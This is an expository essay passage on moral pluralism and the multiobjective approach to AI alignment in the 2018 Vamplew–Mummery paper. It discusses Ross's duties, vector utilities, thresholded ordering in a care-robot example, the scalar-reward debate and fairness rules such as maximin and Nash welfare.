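# Moral pluralism and value conflict in Jane Mummery's work on multiobjective AI alignment

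## The 2018 paper and the moral theories behind it

AI alignment is the problem of making artificial intelligence systems act in keeping with human interests and moral standards. Researchers often picture such a system as an agent that gives every possible outcome a single score and picks the action with the best average score. In *Human-aligned artificial intelligence is a multiobjective problem* (2018), Peter Vamplew, Richard Dazeley, Cameron Foale, Sally Firmin and Jane Mummery argued that ethical theories, legal codes and safety rules all require a decision-maker to consider several factors that can conflict, and that an agent following such a code should keep a separate score for each factor instead of a single overall score. Mummery is a philosopher at Federation University Australia, where the other four were AI researchers. Their claims about moral theory belong to a long dispute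 over whether there is one basic moral value or several.

The article appeared in the refereed journal *Ethics and Information Technology* in March 2018, but it grew out of technical research. In Federation University's *Safety in the spotlight as AI booms* (2022), Vamplew recalled that he was working in a small subfield called multiobjective AI around 2015, when Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and prominent AI researchers signed an open letter on AI's effects on society. Designers in that subfield give a system a list of objectives and some guidance on trading them off. Vamplew gives the example of a self-driving car instructed only to arrive as quickly as possible, which will speed, break the law and burn too much fuel. He and his collaborators saw a use for their methods in safety research, since a system that tracks more of what people care about has fewer loopholes to exploit.

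Some of Mummery's co-authors have continued the work without her. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) disputed the assumption in a paper by David Silver and others that a single-number reward could underpin all intelligence. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, by Vamplew, Hayes and colleagues, later recommended the same family of techniques for cases with conflicting values or stakeholders.

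Mummery's individual contribution to the 2018 paper is unknown. Her name comes last, and she was the only author from the Faculty of Education and Arts, while the other four belonged to the university's learning agents group. Neither the preprint nor the repository record of the published article includes a breakdown of who wrote what, and the Future of Life Institute's *Peter Vamplew* profile only lists the paper among his publications on AI safety. As the philosopher among the five, Mummery may have written the philosophy, but computer scientists also write about Mill and Ross. The biographical note at The Portobello Bookshop gives her main interest as emancipatory movements in "post-foundational philosophy", which is quite different from the moral theories in the paper. It is therefore safer to credit the whole paper to all five.

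### Pluralism, conflict and uncertainty

Moral pluralism is the view that there are several basic moral values or duties, whereas monists hold that there is only one, from which the rest derive. A value conflict arises when no available action fully satisfies every value that applies. Moral uncertainty means not knowing which moral theory or judgement is correct; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* restricts the term to doubt about fundamental moral principles, as opposed to doubt about the facts.

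An example about welfare and beauty in that entry, adapted slightly, shows how moral pluralism, value conflict and moral uncertainty differ. Suppose a town council could fell an avenue of old trees to widen the road to a hospital. One councillor is certain that people's welfare and beauty each matter in their own right. She is a pluralist facing a value conflict, but she has no moral uncertainty. If an engineer finds a route that spares the trees, she will still be a pluralist but will no longer face the conflict. A second councillor is sure that welfare matters but cannot decide whether beauty matters beyond the pleasure people take in it. He is morally uncertain, because he cannot choose between a monist theory and a pluralist one. Both councillors may also not know how many minutes the wider road would save an ambulance, but that is uncertainty about a fact rather than about morality.

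In *Moral pluralism*, Weinstock (1998) distinguishes pluralism from relativism, the idea that every moral outlook is as good as any other, because pluralists accept rational limits on what can count as a moral value. He also treats real moral dilemmas as a possible but not necessary consequence of pluralism, so a pluralist can think that every conflict has a right answer.

Nearly everyone agrees that friendship, paintings and a good night's sleep are all valuable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) calls this non-foundational pluralism, and it is compatible with a single ultimate value to which all these things contribute. Foundational pluralists deny that such a value exists. Their view is contested, although Blum reports that monism, dominant for most of the history of philosophy, now has only a few defenders.

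### Utilitarianism and Ross's duties

One of the two ethical traditions the 2018 paper uses is utilitarianism, which judges an action by how much good it produces. This seems to suit a machine that maximises a number, but utilitarians have never agreed on what the number should measure. Hedonists say it should measure pleasure. Others say it should measure the satisfaction of desires, or a list of goods such as knowledge and friendship that improve a life whether or not the person wants them. Even hedonism may have two parts, because a theory of what makes life go well also needs an account of what makes it go badly, as Shelly Kagan has pointed out.

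Some utilitarians are pluralists outright, or can be read that way. John Stuart Mill held that the higher pleasures of the intellect can outweigh any quantity of bodily pleasure. He judged which pleasure was better by the preference of people who know both. Mill has at least two basic values if that preference is only evidence of which pleasure is better, but just one if the preference is what makes it better. Amartya Sen read him as a pluralist and argued in 1981 that utilitarians can take a "vector view of utility", with different qualities of good as well as different quantities. The phrase is very close to the vector utility of the 2018 paper, which uses a list of separate numbers in place of one. But Sen was describing what is valuable, while an engineer might keep a list of numbers for other reasons.

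A theory can recognise many goods and still be monist at its base. PhilPapers' *Value Pluralism* classes "ideal utilitarianism", which recognises goods besides pleasure, as a pluralist view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts its best-known defender, G. E. Moore, as a foundational monist because he thought that all good things share one simple property, goodness, in differing amounts. The first classification concerns how many kinds of things are good, while the second concerns whether they share a single basic value.

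Duty-based ethics, also called deontology, judges actions by principles and not only by results. Kant is a monist on the usual reading, with one principle behind all the others. The 2018 authors turn instead to the British philosopher W. D. Ross (1877–1971), whose *The Right and the Good* appeared in 1930. Ross named seven duties:

- fidelity: keeping promises and telling the truth
- reparation: making up for wrongs one has done
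- gratitude: repaying what others have done for one
- justice: seeing that benefits go to those who deserve them
- beneficence: improving the lives of others
- self-improvement: improving one's own character and understanding
- non-maleficence: not harming others

Ross used the term "prima facie duty" for a feature of an act that would make the act one's actual duty if no other morally significant feature counted against doing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) describes this idea as the most innovative part of his theory.

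The 2018 paper uses the example of a borrowed gun. The borrower has promised to return it, so the duty of fidelity favours handing it back. But if the owner now means to shoot someone with it, the duty of non-maleficence is a reason to keep it. Almost everyone will say that the borrower should keep the gun. On Ross's account the promise still has moral force, so the borrower owes the owner an explanation and must return the gun once the danger has passed.

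Ross offered no formula for such cases. In his procedure, as Michigan Technological University's *W. D. Ross's Moral Theory* describes it, a person studies the situation until she forms a "considered opinion (it is never more)" about which duty is more pressing. Avoiding harm usually comes before doing good, but this and other rules of thumb have exceptions. This is awkward for someone designing a machine, because Ross supplies the list of objectives but leaves their ranking to judgement. Critics have also long complained that nothing organises the list. If they are right, a designer who copies it cannot check that it is complete.

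### From frameworks to objectives

"Human-aligned artificial intelligence is a multiobjective problem" uses the term "alignment framework" for any code that constrains an AI system, and extends the point about competing factors from ethics to law, war, safety and social norms. Conflicts are easy to find in each. Traffic law forbids a driver to cross a solid line but also requires the driver to avoid hitting a person who has fallen in the lane. In war, commanders must weigh the military advantage of an attack against the harm to civilians. Safety engineers may want a robot to disturb its surroundings as little as possible and also to protect people, but in a fire it may have to break down a door. A dinner guest who dislikes the soup must choose between candour and tact when the host asks about it. These conflicts differ in kind, since lawyers can use precedents and courts to settle theirs,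 while the dinner guest has no comparable procedure.

The argument of Vamplew and colleagues can be set out in four steps:

1. An alignment framework constrains a primary goal, so an aligned agent has both a task and a set of limits to respect.
2. Frameworks contain factors that compete with one another.
3. One framework may not be enough.
4. Therefore any aligned agent must weigh several objectives.

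This is closer to three separate arguments for one conclusion than to a single chain of reasoning. That is a strength, because an objection to one premise does not undermine the others.

The claim that frameworks contain competing factors is the most open to objection, because a utilitarian who recognizes only one value can reject it. For a strict hedonist, the case of the borrowed gun involves no clash of duties. Broken promises cause distress and weaken trust, shootings cause far more suffering, and both go into one sum. The sum may be hard to work out, but the hedonist will say that the difficulty is in predicting the effects.

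Pluralists reply by pointing to regret. Michael Stocker and Bernard Williams argued that a person can choose rightly and still reasonably regret the option she turned down, which would make no sense if she had only chosen more of the same thing over less. Thomas Hurka answered for the monists that if someone can give five units of pleasure to A or ten to B, giving ten to B is better, but it is still reasonable to regret that A gets nothing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this answer is incomplete. On the monist's own theory, A's share has no moral importance apart from the total, so the loss is not the moral loss that Stocker and Williams had in mind. The entry calls the result an impasse, which seems fair, and an unresolved debate doesn't justify assuming that *every* ethical framework contains plural values.

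Monists have a harder time showing that their one value is not several. "Well-being" may be a convenient name for pleasure, health and achievement taken together. If so, a theory that maximises well-being is actually pluralist. Ruth Chang has observed that the simpler a monist makes the good, the less it explains the complexity of actual choices. The premise therefore applies to more theories than first appears, though not to plain hedonism.

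Disagreement among theorists is weaker evidence for moral pluralism than it may seem. If one utilitarian says that only pleasure matters and another says that only satisfied desires do, each believes in a single value, and at most one of them is right. Two doctors who disagree about the cause of a fever have not shown that it has two causes. The dispute leaves everyone else with moral uncertainty. A designer might hedge by building both measures into a machine, which could be a sensible way to cope with ignorance but would not be evidence that value is plural. The complexity of moral choices does not establish pluralism either, since monists have their own explanations for it.

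The premise about constraints is almost enough to establish the conclusion on its own, and it does not depend on moral pluralism. An agent with a job to do and a code to obey has two objectives, however many moral values there are. For example, an agent that must make coffee without injuring anyone has two objectives even if preventing suffering is the only thing that matters morally, because making coffee is not a moral value.

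There are two objections to the claim that such an agent "must weigh several objectives". First, a designer can use the moral code as a filter that removes forbidden actions, and the agent can then maximise its one goal among those that remain. This agent never weighs the code against its goal unless every available action breaks some rule, or the rules deal in risks and degrees, as rules about harm usually do. Second, a thoroughgoing utilitarian can deny that the primary goal is separate from morality. On that view, making coffee is worthwhile only so far as it improves someone's life, so the agent has a single aim. Few people would build a coffee machine this way, but a claim about "any" agent has to cover this case too.

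The premise that one framework may not be enough is stronger as a practical claim than as a philosophical one. Many lawful acts are wrong, local customs can be cruel, and the law binds a machine's makers whatever they believe about ethics. A monist can accept this by separating the standard that makes an act right from the method an agent should use to decide. Someone who thinks that only welfare matters may still expect better results from a machine that tracks law, safety and courtesy separately than from one that tries to calculate welfare directly. The paper's recommendation can therefore appeal to people who reject pluralism, provided its authors defend it as a method of decision and not as an account of what is valuable.

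### Virtue and care

The paper leaves out two traditions. Virtue ethicists start from character and ask what an honest or generous person would do. Care ethicists start from relationships and the responsibilities that come with them. Their approach grew out of feminist philosophy, a subject on which Mummery has co-written a book. Both traditions could supply further objectives, but Christine Swanton and Elizabeth Anderson argue that different values call for different responses, and that promoting as much of a value as possible is only one of them. Anderson gives the example of parents, who do not love an "aggregate child collective" whose total they try to raise, and who would not sacrifice one child to benefit another. Giving each value its own score keeps the values separate, but an agent that tries to raise every score still responds to all of them in the same way.

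Reinforcement learning trains a program by giving it numerical rewards, from which it learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions. In *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, Ghasemi and Crowley (2025) suggest giving each virtue its own component of the reward, so that honesty and fairness, for instance, have separate running totals. One policy is then clearly better than another only if it does at least as well on every component and better on at least one. Many policies usually remain after that comparison, and a designer could narrow them down by requiring a minimum level of each virtue. Ghasemi and Crowley admit that this still doesn't fully determine which of the remaining policies to choose.

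Ghasemi and Crowley also want to test whether a virtue lasts. A trader who is honest only while honesty is profitable does not have the virtue, but could still get a high honesty score in training. They would therefore change the agent's incentives or its partners and see whether the behaviour persists. This takes virtue ethics more seriously than adding a column to a table would. The minimum levels are still a problem, however, because Ghasemi and Crowley describe a virtue as a balanced mean between extremes. A minimum guards against only one extreme, so an agent can meet the minimum for generosity by giving away everything its owner has.

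The paper is a research agenda and reports no experiments of its own. It does draw on earlier work that trained an agent to stay close to a "virtue prior", a model policy that favours, say, the honest action. The quantity that agent maximises is

expected reward − λ × L

where L measures how far the agent's action probabilities depart from the model's, and λ sets how much the departure matters. In a small game based on *Papers, Please*, raising λ made the agent choose the virtuous action more often. But the formula yields a single number, and a large enough reward can make up for any lapse from the model. Ghasemi and Crowley ask whether ethical guidance of every kind must in the end be reduced to one reward in this way, and suggest that, if it must, the fault may lie in the structure of standard reinforcement learning.

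## Keeping moral values as separate objectives

An agent that picks the action with the best average score follows the rule of maximum expected utility (MEU). The score of an outcome is its utility, and the average weights each utility by the outcome's probability:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here P(o | a) is the probability of outcome o if the agent takes action a, and U(o) is that outcome's utility.

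A designer can include a duty in this calculation by penalizing the agent for breaking it. In the 2018 paper's example, the penalty for lying is 1,000. The agent will usually be honest, but it will lie whenever it expects to gain more than 1,000. Ross also let a weightier duty override honesty, but in this calculation a large enough saving on electricity could override it too. An infinite penalty does not help, because every action with any chance of ending in a lie then becomes infinitely bad, and the agent has no reason to prefer a tiny chance to a large one.

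In their 2018 paper, Mummery and her coauthors object to adding all objectives into a single score because the result depends on arbitrary scales, some compromises would never be chosen under any weights, and many people refuse to measure economic and moral goods on a common scale.

### The care robot

A robot that looks after a patient at home may have to weigh compliance with treatment against the patient's autonomy. Suppose it has five ways of dealing with a man who is reluctant to take his tablets. The scores are illustrative, and 1 is the best possible.

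| Action | Compliance | Autonomy | Sum with equal weights | Sum with weights ⅔ and ⅓ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1: give the tablets whatever he says | 1.0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| a2: leave it entirely to him | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| a3: press him until he gives in | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| a4: remind him often and call a nurse if he refuses | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| a5: explain the risks, then accept his answer | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

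The last two columns use a weighted sum:

f = w₁ × compliance + w₂ × autonomy

With equal weights, the robot chooses a2. It keeps choosing a2 as the weight on compliance rises, until compliance counts exactly twice as much as autonomy and the two actions tie. With any more weight on compliance, it chooses a1 and gives the tablets whatever the patient says, so no set of weights makes it choose an action between a1 and a2.

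A mixture of a1 and a2 in the proportions 0.4 to 0.6 scores 0.7 for compliance and 0.6 for autonomy, which is better than a5 on one count and equal on the other. The weighted sum of the mixture is the average of the sums for a1 and a2 in the same proportions, so one of those two always has a higher sum than a5. The same argument rules out a3 and a4. On a graph, these compromises lie in a dip below the straight line from a1 to a2. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, describe such options as lying in a concave region of the Pareto front, the set of options for which no alternative is better on one count without being worse on another.

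The problem of scales is simpler. If the clinic records compliance as a percentage, a1 scores 100 and a2 scores 50, while autonomy still runs from 0 to 1. Equal weights now favour a1 by 50 to 25.5, although nothing about the patient has changed. A designer can correct the weights, but it is difficult to know what the correct weights are, since no measurement shows how much autonomy is worth one unit of compliance.

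The objection to mixing economic and moral goods is partly a report of what people think. Many would be appalled by a robot that overruled patients to save nursing hours, even if its formula heavily penalized doing so. But governments put a money value on preventing a death when they decide which roads to improve, and they could hardly set a budget otherwise. People's reluctance is a good reason not to hide the rate at which moral goods are traded for economic ones in a formula, but a weaker reason to think that no rate is acceptable.

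### Vectors and thresholds

The paper's alternative, multiobjective maximum expected utility (MOMEU), works with a vector utility, which has one entry for each objective:

U(o) = (U₁(o), U₂(o), …, Uₙ(o))

The agent works out the expected value of each entry, and a selection rule f ranks the resulting vectors. A weighted sum is one possible f, so the change of format achieves nothing by itself. The rule that helps the care robot is thresholded lexicographic ordering. Dictionaries order words lexicographically, by the first letter and then by the second where the first letters match. Write A for autonomy, C for compliance and T for the threshold. The robot prefers action a to action b if

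min(A(a), T) > min(A(b), T)

or if these two are equal and C(a) > C(b). Autonomy above T earns no extra credit.

With T at 0.5, only a2 and a5 reach the threshold, and a5 wins because its compliance is higher. With T at 0.25, a4 also qualifies and wins with a compliance of 0.8. The other three actions also win at some threshold: a1 at 0, a3 at 0.1, and a2 at anything above 0.6.

The robot can now choose the compromises, but the designer has to choose T, which is as much a moral decision as choosing weights. It may be easier to discuss, because a nurse can probably say what minimum of respect a patient should get more readily than how much of one value to give up for another. Thresholds can also make the robot's choice change abruptly. Raising T from 0.6 to 0.61 switches it from a5 to a2. If no action reaches the threshold, the smallest gain in autonomy outweighs any loss of compliance. With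 T at 0.5, for example, the robot would prefer compliance of 0.1 and autonomy of 0.41 to compliance of 0.9 and autonomy of 0.40.

Random choice causes a further problem because MOMEU ranks expected scores. A robot that tossed a coin each morning between a1 and a2 would have expected scores of 0.75 for compliance and 0.5 for autonomy. With T at 0.5, MOMEU would rank this above a5. Yet a patient whom the robot overrules on about half of all days does not get the minimum respect that the threshold should secure. In *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley distinguish two criteria. An agent can average the results and then apply its rule, or apply the rule to each result and then average. They see an advantage in vectors because an agent with a vector can do either, whereas an agent with a ready-made single reward can only apply the rule first. But this patient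 needs the rule applied first, so a single reward would be enough.

### Values that resist comparison

For any two vectors, the selection rule must rank one higher or treat them as tied. The agent records the values separately but compares them when it chooses. This is compatible with the view that there are several basic values, but not with the further view that some of them are incomparable.

Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) draw on Ruth Chang's work to discuss this problem in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*. Happiness and justice may be impossible to compare in the abstract, and Chang notes that a stick cannot be greater than a billiard ball except in some respect, such as mass or length. Any goal that a designer writes as a single reward must satisfy completeness, the axiom that an agent can rank every pair of outcomes. Abel and colleagues apply this objection to single-number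 rewards, but it also applies to MOMEU, because a rule that ranks every pair of vectors satisfies completeness too.

Chang thinks that many hard cases are comparable. Two options can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they are not equally good. Suppose that a4 and a5 seem evenly matched. If they were equal, any small improvement to a4, such as politer reminders, would make it better than a5. Often it does not, so the options were not equal. To argue that they are still comparable, Chang uses a chain of cases. A badly bungled version of a4 is clearly worse than a5, and a series of small improvements turns that version into a4. It is hard to believe that any one of these improvements makes comparison impossible.

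Thresholded ordering cannot represent parity, because the slightest gain in compliance breaks a tie between two actions. A defender can point out that the robot has to do something, so a single choice does not imply that the chosen option is better. But a fixed rule makes the robot repeat that choice whenever the same scores come up, and from outside that looks just like a belief that one option is better.

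A designer can avoid some of this by leaving the comparison to a person. Vamplew and colleagues suggest that an agent could learn the best policy for each of many selection rules and let someone choose among those policies. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues also imagine a parrot loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh animal safety against human safety, damage and production. They propose that the system ask a responsible human what to do, or shut down safely if it cannot reach one. If the parrot flies into the production line, there is no time for either, so the system has to apply some selection rule at once and report what it did.

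### Would a single number do?

The failure of weighted sums does not prove that the care robot needs a vector. A designer could score each action with

10 × min(autonomy, T) + compliance

This is a single number, but not a weighted sum of the two original scores. With T at 0.5, a5 gets 5.6 and a2 gets 5.5, and with T at 0.25, a4 gets 3.3 and a5 gets 3.1, so the choices are the same as before. In a one-step choice among finitely many options, every complete and consistent ranking has a single-number utility that reproduces it. Vamplew and colleagues are right that no single number can represent a lexicographic ordering in general, but this matters only where scores can differ by arbitrarily small amounts. If the robot records autonomy to two decimal places, a multiplier above 100 is enough to preserve the ordering.

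The mathematical point matters more when outcomes are uncertain. No finite multiplier can guarantee that a gain in compliance never justifies a slight chance of losing autonomy, because that chance can always be smaller. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) identifies a condition under which such strict priorities require an ordered list of utilities. It also proves that an agent with these utilities still has a fixed policy that is best from every starting point, which may not exist when an agent maximises one reward within a limit on another. Few people would want priorities this strict, however, because a robot that followed them would give up all treatment to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance of overruling someone.

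Using a single number causes practical problems when the robot makes many decisions in a row. Suppose the autonomy threshold applies to a whole week. On Wednesday the robot needs to know what it did on Monday and Tuesday, and it cannot calculate its final score until Sunday. Vamplew and colleagues accept that a nonlinear single reward can handle such a task, but the agent gets no reward until the end, which slows learning. It must also keep a running total for each objective, and those totals already make up most of a vector.

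Separate scores are useful even where one number would produce the same behaviour. An agent that has learned how its actions affect each objective can reuse that knowledge in a new task, or when people revise their priorities. If a hospital lowers T from 0.5 to 0.25, the care robot only has to compare its existing scores again, whereas an agent trained only on the combined score must learn again from a new one. Separate scores also make choices easier to explain. The robot can report that in choosing a5 over a4 it gave up 0.2 of compliance for 0.35 of autonomy. This is mostly a convenience, since a programmer could log the same figures for a single-number agent, and the explanation is only as good as the measure of autonomy behind it. Vamplew and colleagues concede that multiobjective learning generally takes more computation, and that the amount grows with the number of objectives.

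### The dispute over scalar reward

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, propose that intelligence and its associated abilities can arise from maximising reward. A squirrel that minimises its hunger, for instance, has to recognise nuts, remember where it put them and mislead other squirrels about their location. They define reward as a scalar, a single number, which they say can represent weighted combinations of objectives. They treat multiobjective learning as a special case whose solutions will not usually generalise. Vamplew and colleagues recall that Richard Sutton, a co-author, was blunter after a talk by their group in 2015, when he said that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem".

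In reply, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues point out that a scalar is a vector of length one, so the multiobjective case is the general one. They grant that a scalar reward may be enough for imitation and for acquiring knowledge, but argue that it is not enough for social intelligence, where an agent has to balance its own aims against those of others. They also note that animals must respond to pain immediately but can go hours without food, and that their brains value food more highly when they are hungry. Evolution may have selected only for reproduction, but it produced animals with many separate drives. A designer can specify separate rewards from the start, without waiting for an agent to develop them.

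Much of this concerns how intelligence arises rather than whether one number can express a goal. Silver and colleagues themselves distinguish their proposal from Sutton's older "reward hypothesis" that maximising a cumulative scalar reward can capture all goals and purposes. The difference matters because, in their own example, an agent becomes highly capable by collecting round pebbles, and its abilities would not show that its goal was a good one. Sutton's hypothesis is the one that bears on moral pluralism, and later work has made it much more precise.

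*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) considers Markov rewards, which depend only on the current situation and action, and proves that they cannot express some tasks in some environments. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling and colleagues (2022) set out the exact conditions under which the hypothesis holds. As Abel and colleagues summarise them, the preferences behind a goal must satisfy the four standard axioms of expected utility theory (including completeness) and a fifth axiom about timing. According to *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024), scalar Markov rewards can express almost no multiobjective tasks.

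This favours Vamplew's side on what scalar rewards can express over time. It is consistent with the single-number formula for the care robot, which covers one decision and so needs no memory. Sutton's defenders could still argue that rational preferences *ought* to satisfy the axioms and that a goal which breaks them is confused. Pluralists who believe in incomparable values will reject that philosophical claim.

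### Thresholds against smoother rules

In their 2021 paper *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas tested whether a gradual rule could replace the threshold. They used four small grid worlds with one reward for performance and another, called alignment, for avoiding side effects. In Doors, the fastest route takes six moves but leaves doors open, while the desired route takes eight because the agent closes the doors behind it. In Sokoban, the agent must move a box without trapping it in a corner. In the other two worlds, the agent carries bottles, which in one version break if it drops them.

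They compared the thresholded rule with four smoother ones, each of which applies a curve to every objective and adds the results. The most successful, which they call SFELLA, uses

f(x) = ln(x + 1) if x > 0

f(x) = 1 − e^(−x) if x ≤ 0

A gain of 3 therefore counts for about 1.4, and a loss of 3 for about −19. They ran each world under nine settings: the original, and eight with either the performance or the alignment reward multiplied by 0.01, 0.1, 10 or 100. The thresholded agent and the best of the others differed during learning, but did almost equally well when learning was switched off after 5,000 episodes. Each pair in the table gives the thresholded agent's average score, then SFELLA's.

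| World | Original settings | Performance × 100 | Alignment × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable Bottles | 2.55 / 5.57 | 2.04 / 5.38 | −0.21 / −4.33 |
| Unbreakable Bottles | 26.40 / 27.44 | 27.41 / 27.11 | 17.02 / 16.39 |
| Doors | 4.51 / 4.31 | 4.01 / 4.94 | 2.06 / 2.98 |
| Sokoban | 10.91 / 11.06 | 9.90 / 10.86 | 10.67 / 2.97 |

SFELLA's clearest advantage was in Breakable Bottles, but it lost that advantage when the alignment reward was a hundred times larger. The thresholded agent's scores barely changed when the performance reward grew. In theory they should not change at all, because the agent compares performance only with performance. This partly answers the worry about arbitrary scales. Smooth rules offer no such guarantee, and the score of one that uses the curve 1 − e^(−x) throughout fell from 4.61 to −16.27 in Breakable Bottles.

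The scoring method limits what we can conclude about morality from these results. Smith and colleagues graded every agent by a weighted sum, in which one unit of alignment was worth between 10 and 50 units of performance, depending on the world. They therefore measured how quickly agents using each rule learned to score well on a weighted sum, the standard that the 2018 paper rejects.

### Reasons in place of scores

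Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, does not use scores to settle moral conflicts. Her agent delivers packages across a narrow bridge and learns rules such as "if someone is in the water, rescue them" and "if someone is on the bridge, do not push them off". When it goes wrong, a "moral judge" names the reason it neglected. The agent adds that reason to its rules and ranks it above those it had acted on. The ranking may be incomplete, and if two duties conflict and neither is ranked above the other, the agent picks one at random to avoid standing still. This allows for incomparable values, but a random choice is a poor substitute for the considered opinion that Ross asked for.

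Dargasz compared the reason-based agent with a multiobjective agent that used a weighted sum, with enough weight on morality to prioritize it over delivery. Over 1,000 episodes, both agents delivered every package and rescued everyone who ended up in the water. The reason-based agent pushed someone off the bridge in 44 episodes, always in a conflict where it followed the judge's instruction to put rescue first. The weighted-sum agent pushed nobody because it had learned that it could wait for the bridge to clear and still arrive in time.

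Dargasz regards that as overfitting. The agent had learned the timing of one artificial world and went to wait at the spot where a person always fell in. She may be right, but she could not test the rival agent in worlds with random events, because its training method does not work there. Her own agent did worse in such worlds. With a 10 per cent chance of drowning at each step, it saved 761 people in 1,000 trials that began with the two duties in conflict, and pushed someone off the bridge in 456. With a 30 per cent chance, it saved only 413 and pushed almost as many. Its rules ignore probabilities, so it kept rushing to rescues that were more likely to fail. Dargasz acknowledges this limitation and compares it to the charge of fanaticism against strict deontology. She also did not test a thresholded agent, and the rival she did test added pushing and rescuing together in one moral score.

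Dargasz also co-wrote a paper on a successor design, *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026). The design divides an agent into a module that works out which kinds of action are permissible, a second that chooses the most effective of these, and a guard that blocks everything else. The paper criticises most AI systems for combining moral requirements and practical goals into one target, even when that target has several dimensions. If a care robot of this kind ruled out a1, a3 and a4, it would choose a5 for its better compliance, as it does with a threshold of 0.5. But the patient's family could ask why a4 was wrong and dispute the reason, whereas with a threshold they could dispute only a number.

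## Conflicts between people and between moral theories

A care robot on a hospital ward has many patients, and the time it gives to one is time away from the others. The 2018 paper handles conflicts between people in the same way as conflicts between duties. Each person's utility gets its own entry in the vector, and a selection rule ranks the results. Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism amounts to adding up the entries. Mummery and her coauthors replace his sum with maximin, a rule from John Rawls's theory of justice that ranks each option by how well the worst-off person does:

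f(U₁, …, Uₙ) = min(U₁, …, Uₙ)

### Helping the worst off

Suppose that one way of running the ward gives three patients utilities of (9, 9, 1) and another gives them (5, 5, 5). Bentham's sum favours the unequal arrangement, which totals 19 rather than 15, whereas maximin favours the equal one, which gives the worst-off patient 5 rather than 1. Many people would agree with maximin here, but far fewer would if the choice were between (1.1, 2, 2) and (1.0, 100, 100). Maximin selects (1.1, 2, 2), so two patients lose 98 units each to give the third an extra 0.1. This is the standard objection to maximin. Rawls had a partial answer, which was that he meant his principle for the basic institutions of a society and not for small-scale decisions such as how a doctor treats patients, but this doesn't help a designer who wants to put maximin in a robot.

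Thresholds don't solve the problem either. A robot could first bring the worst-off patient up to a level T and then maximise the total. It would choose (5, 5, 5) over (9, 9, 1) only if T is above 1, but it would choose (1.0, 100, 100) over (1.1, 2, 2) only if T is 1 or less. No threshold gives the popular answer in both cases.

In their 2024 overview of multiobjective learning, Vamplew and colleagues describe two smoother rules that other researchers have used to make agents fair. The generalised Gini rule sorts people's utilities from lowest to highest and gives the lowest the largest weight. Nash social welfare multiplies the n utilities together and takes the nth root. The Gini weights in this table are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

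| Rule | (9, 9, 1) | (5, 5, 5) | (1.1, 2, 2) | (1.0, 100, 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 19 | 15 | 5.1 | 201 |
| Maximin | 1 | 5 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Generalised Gini | 4.2 | 5.0 | 1.5 | 40.6 |
| Nash welfare | 4.3 | 5.0 | 1.6 | 21.5 |

Another advantage of Nash welfare is that its rankings don't depend on the units used for each person's utility. This matters because nobody knows how to check that one patient's 5 is worth the same as another's. If the robot measured the third patient's utility in units a tenth of the size, (9, 9, 1) would become (9, 9, 10) and (5, 5, 5) would become (5, 5, 50). Maximin would then rank the unequal arrangement higher, but Nash welfare would still rank the equal one higher, since both products would grow tenfold. Nash welfare does depend on where each person's zero is set. Adding 10 to each of the original utilities gives products of 3,971 for the unequal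 arrangement and 3,375 for the equal one, which reverses the ranking.

### Expected and actual shares

Suppose there is one dose of a drug and two patients who need it. The robot can bring about (1, 0) or (0, 1), or toss a coin between them, which gives each patient an expected share of 0.5. If the robot applies maximin to expected shares, the toss scores 0.5, compared with 0 for giving the dose to either patient outright. If it applies maximin to actual outcomes, the toss also scores 0, because one patient always goes without. The robot might also be able to split the dose, with a poorer result of (0.3, 0.3). Splitting scores 0.3 either way, which is worse than the toss on expected shares but better on actual outcomes.

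MOMEU averages first, so it favours the toss. Averaging first was a mistake for the patient whom a robot overruled on half of all days, but it is easier to defend here. A patient who loses a fair toss had the same chance as the other, so she has less to complain about than one whom the robot passed over. She is still ill, though, so a designer who cares mainly about results should apply maximin to outcomes.

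This example is also a stronger argument for vectors than the care robot's thresholds. If (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally good, a single-number agent that maximises expected utility must give the toss the same score as either one, so it can never prefer the toss for being fair. A defender of single numbers can reply that "losing after a fair toss" is a different outcome from "losing without one" and should have its own score. That works, but the designer must then include facts about the procedure in the description of every outcome.

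### Doubt about the right theory

The preprint of the 2018 paper does not use the term "moral uncertainty" or offer a theory of it, but it makes three closely related points. It notes that people disagree about what a utilitarian should maximise. It says thresholds have the advantage that designers can change them as social values change. It also suggests combining several designers' utility functions with a trimmed average, which discards the extreme scores before averaging the rest.

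Adjustable thresholds let a machine follow changes in moral opinion, including changes for the worse. A society that lost interest in the autonomy of old people could lower the care robot's threshold as easily as a more enlightened society could raise it.

The trimmed average is meant to catch design errors. If four designers score an act at 0.8, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7 and a fifth scores it at 0, the fifth has probably made a mistake. But suppose the same five scores come from five moral views. The ordinary average is 0.6. The trimmed average, which drops the highest and lowest scores, is 0.73, so the act now ranks above an alternative that all five views score at 0.65. The dropped zero may come from the only view on which the act violates someone's rights. Early opponents of slavery were outliers too, and a trimmed average would have discarded their objection.

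### Maximising expected choiceworthiness

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, would keep the dissenting view and weight it by how likely it is to be correct. They use "choiceworthiness" for the strength of the reasons in favour of an option, and "credence" for a degree of belief. Their default rule is to choose the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness:

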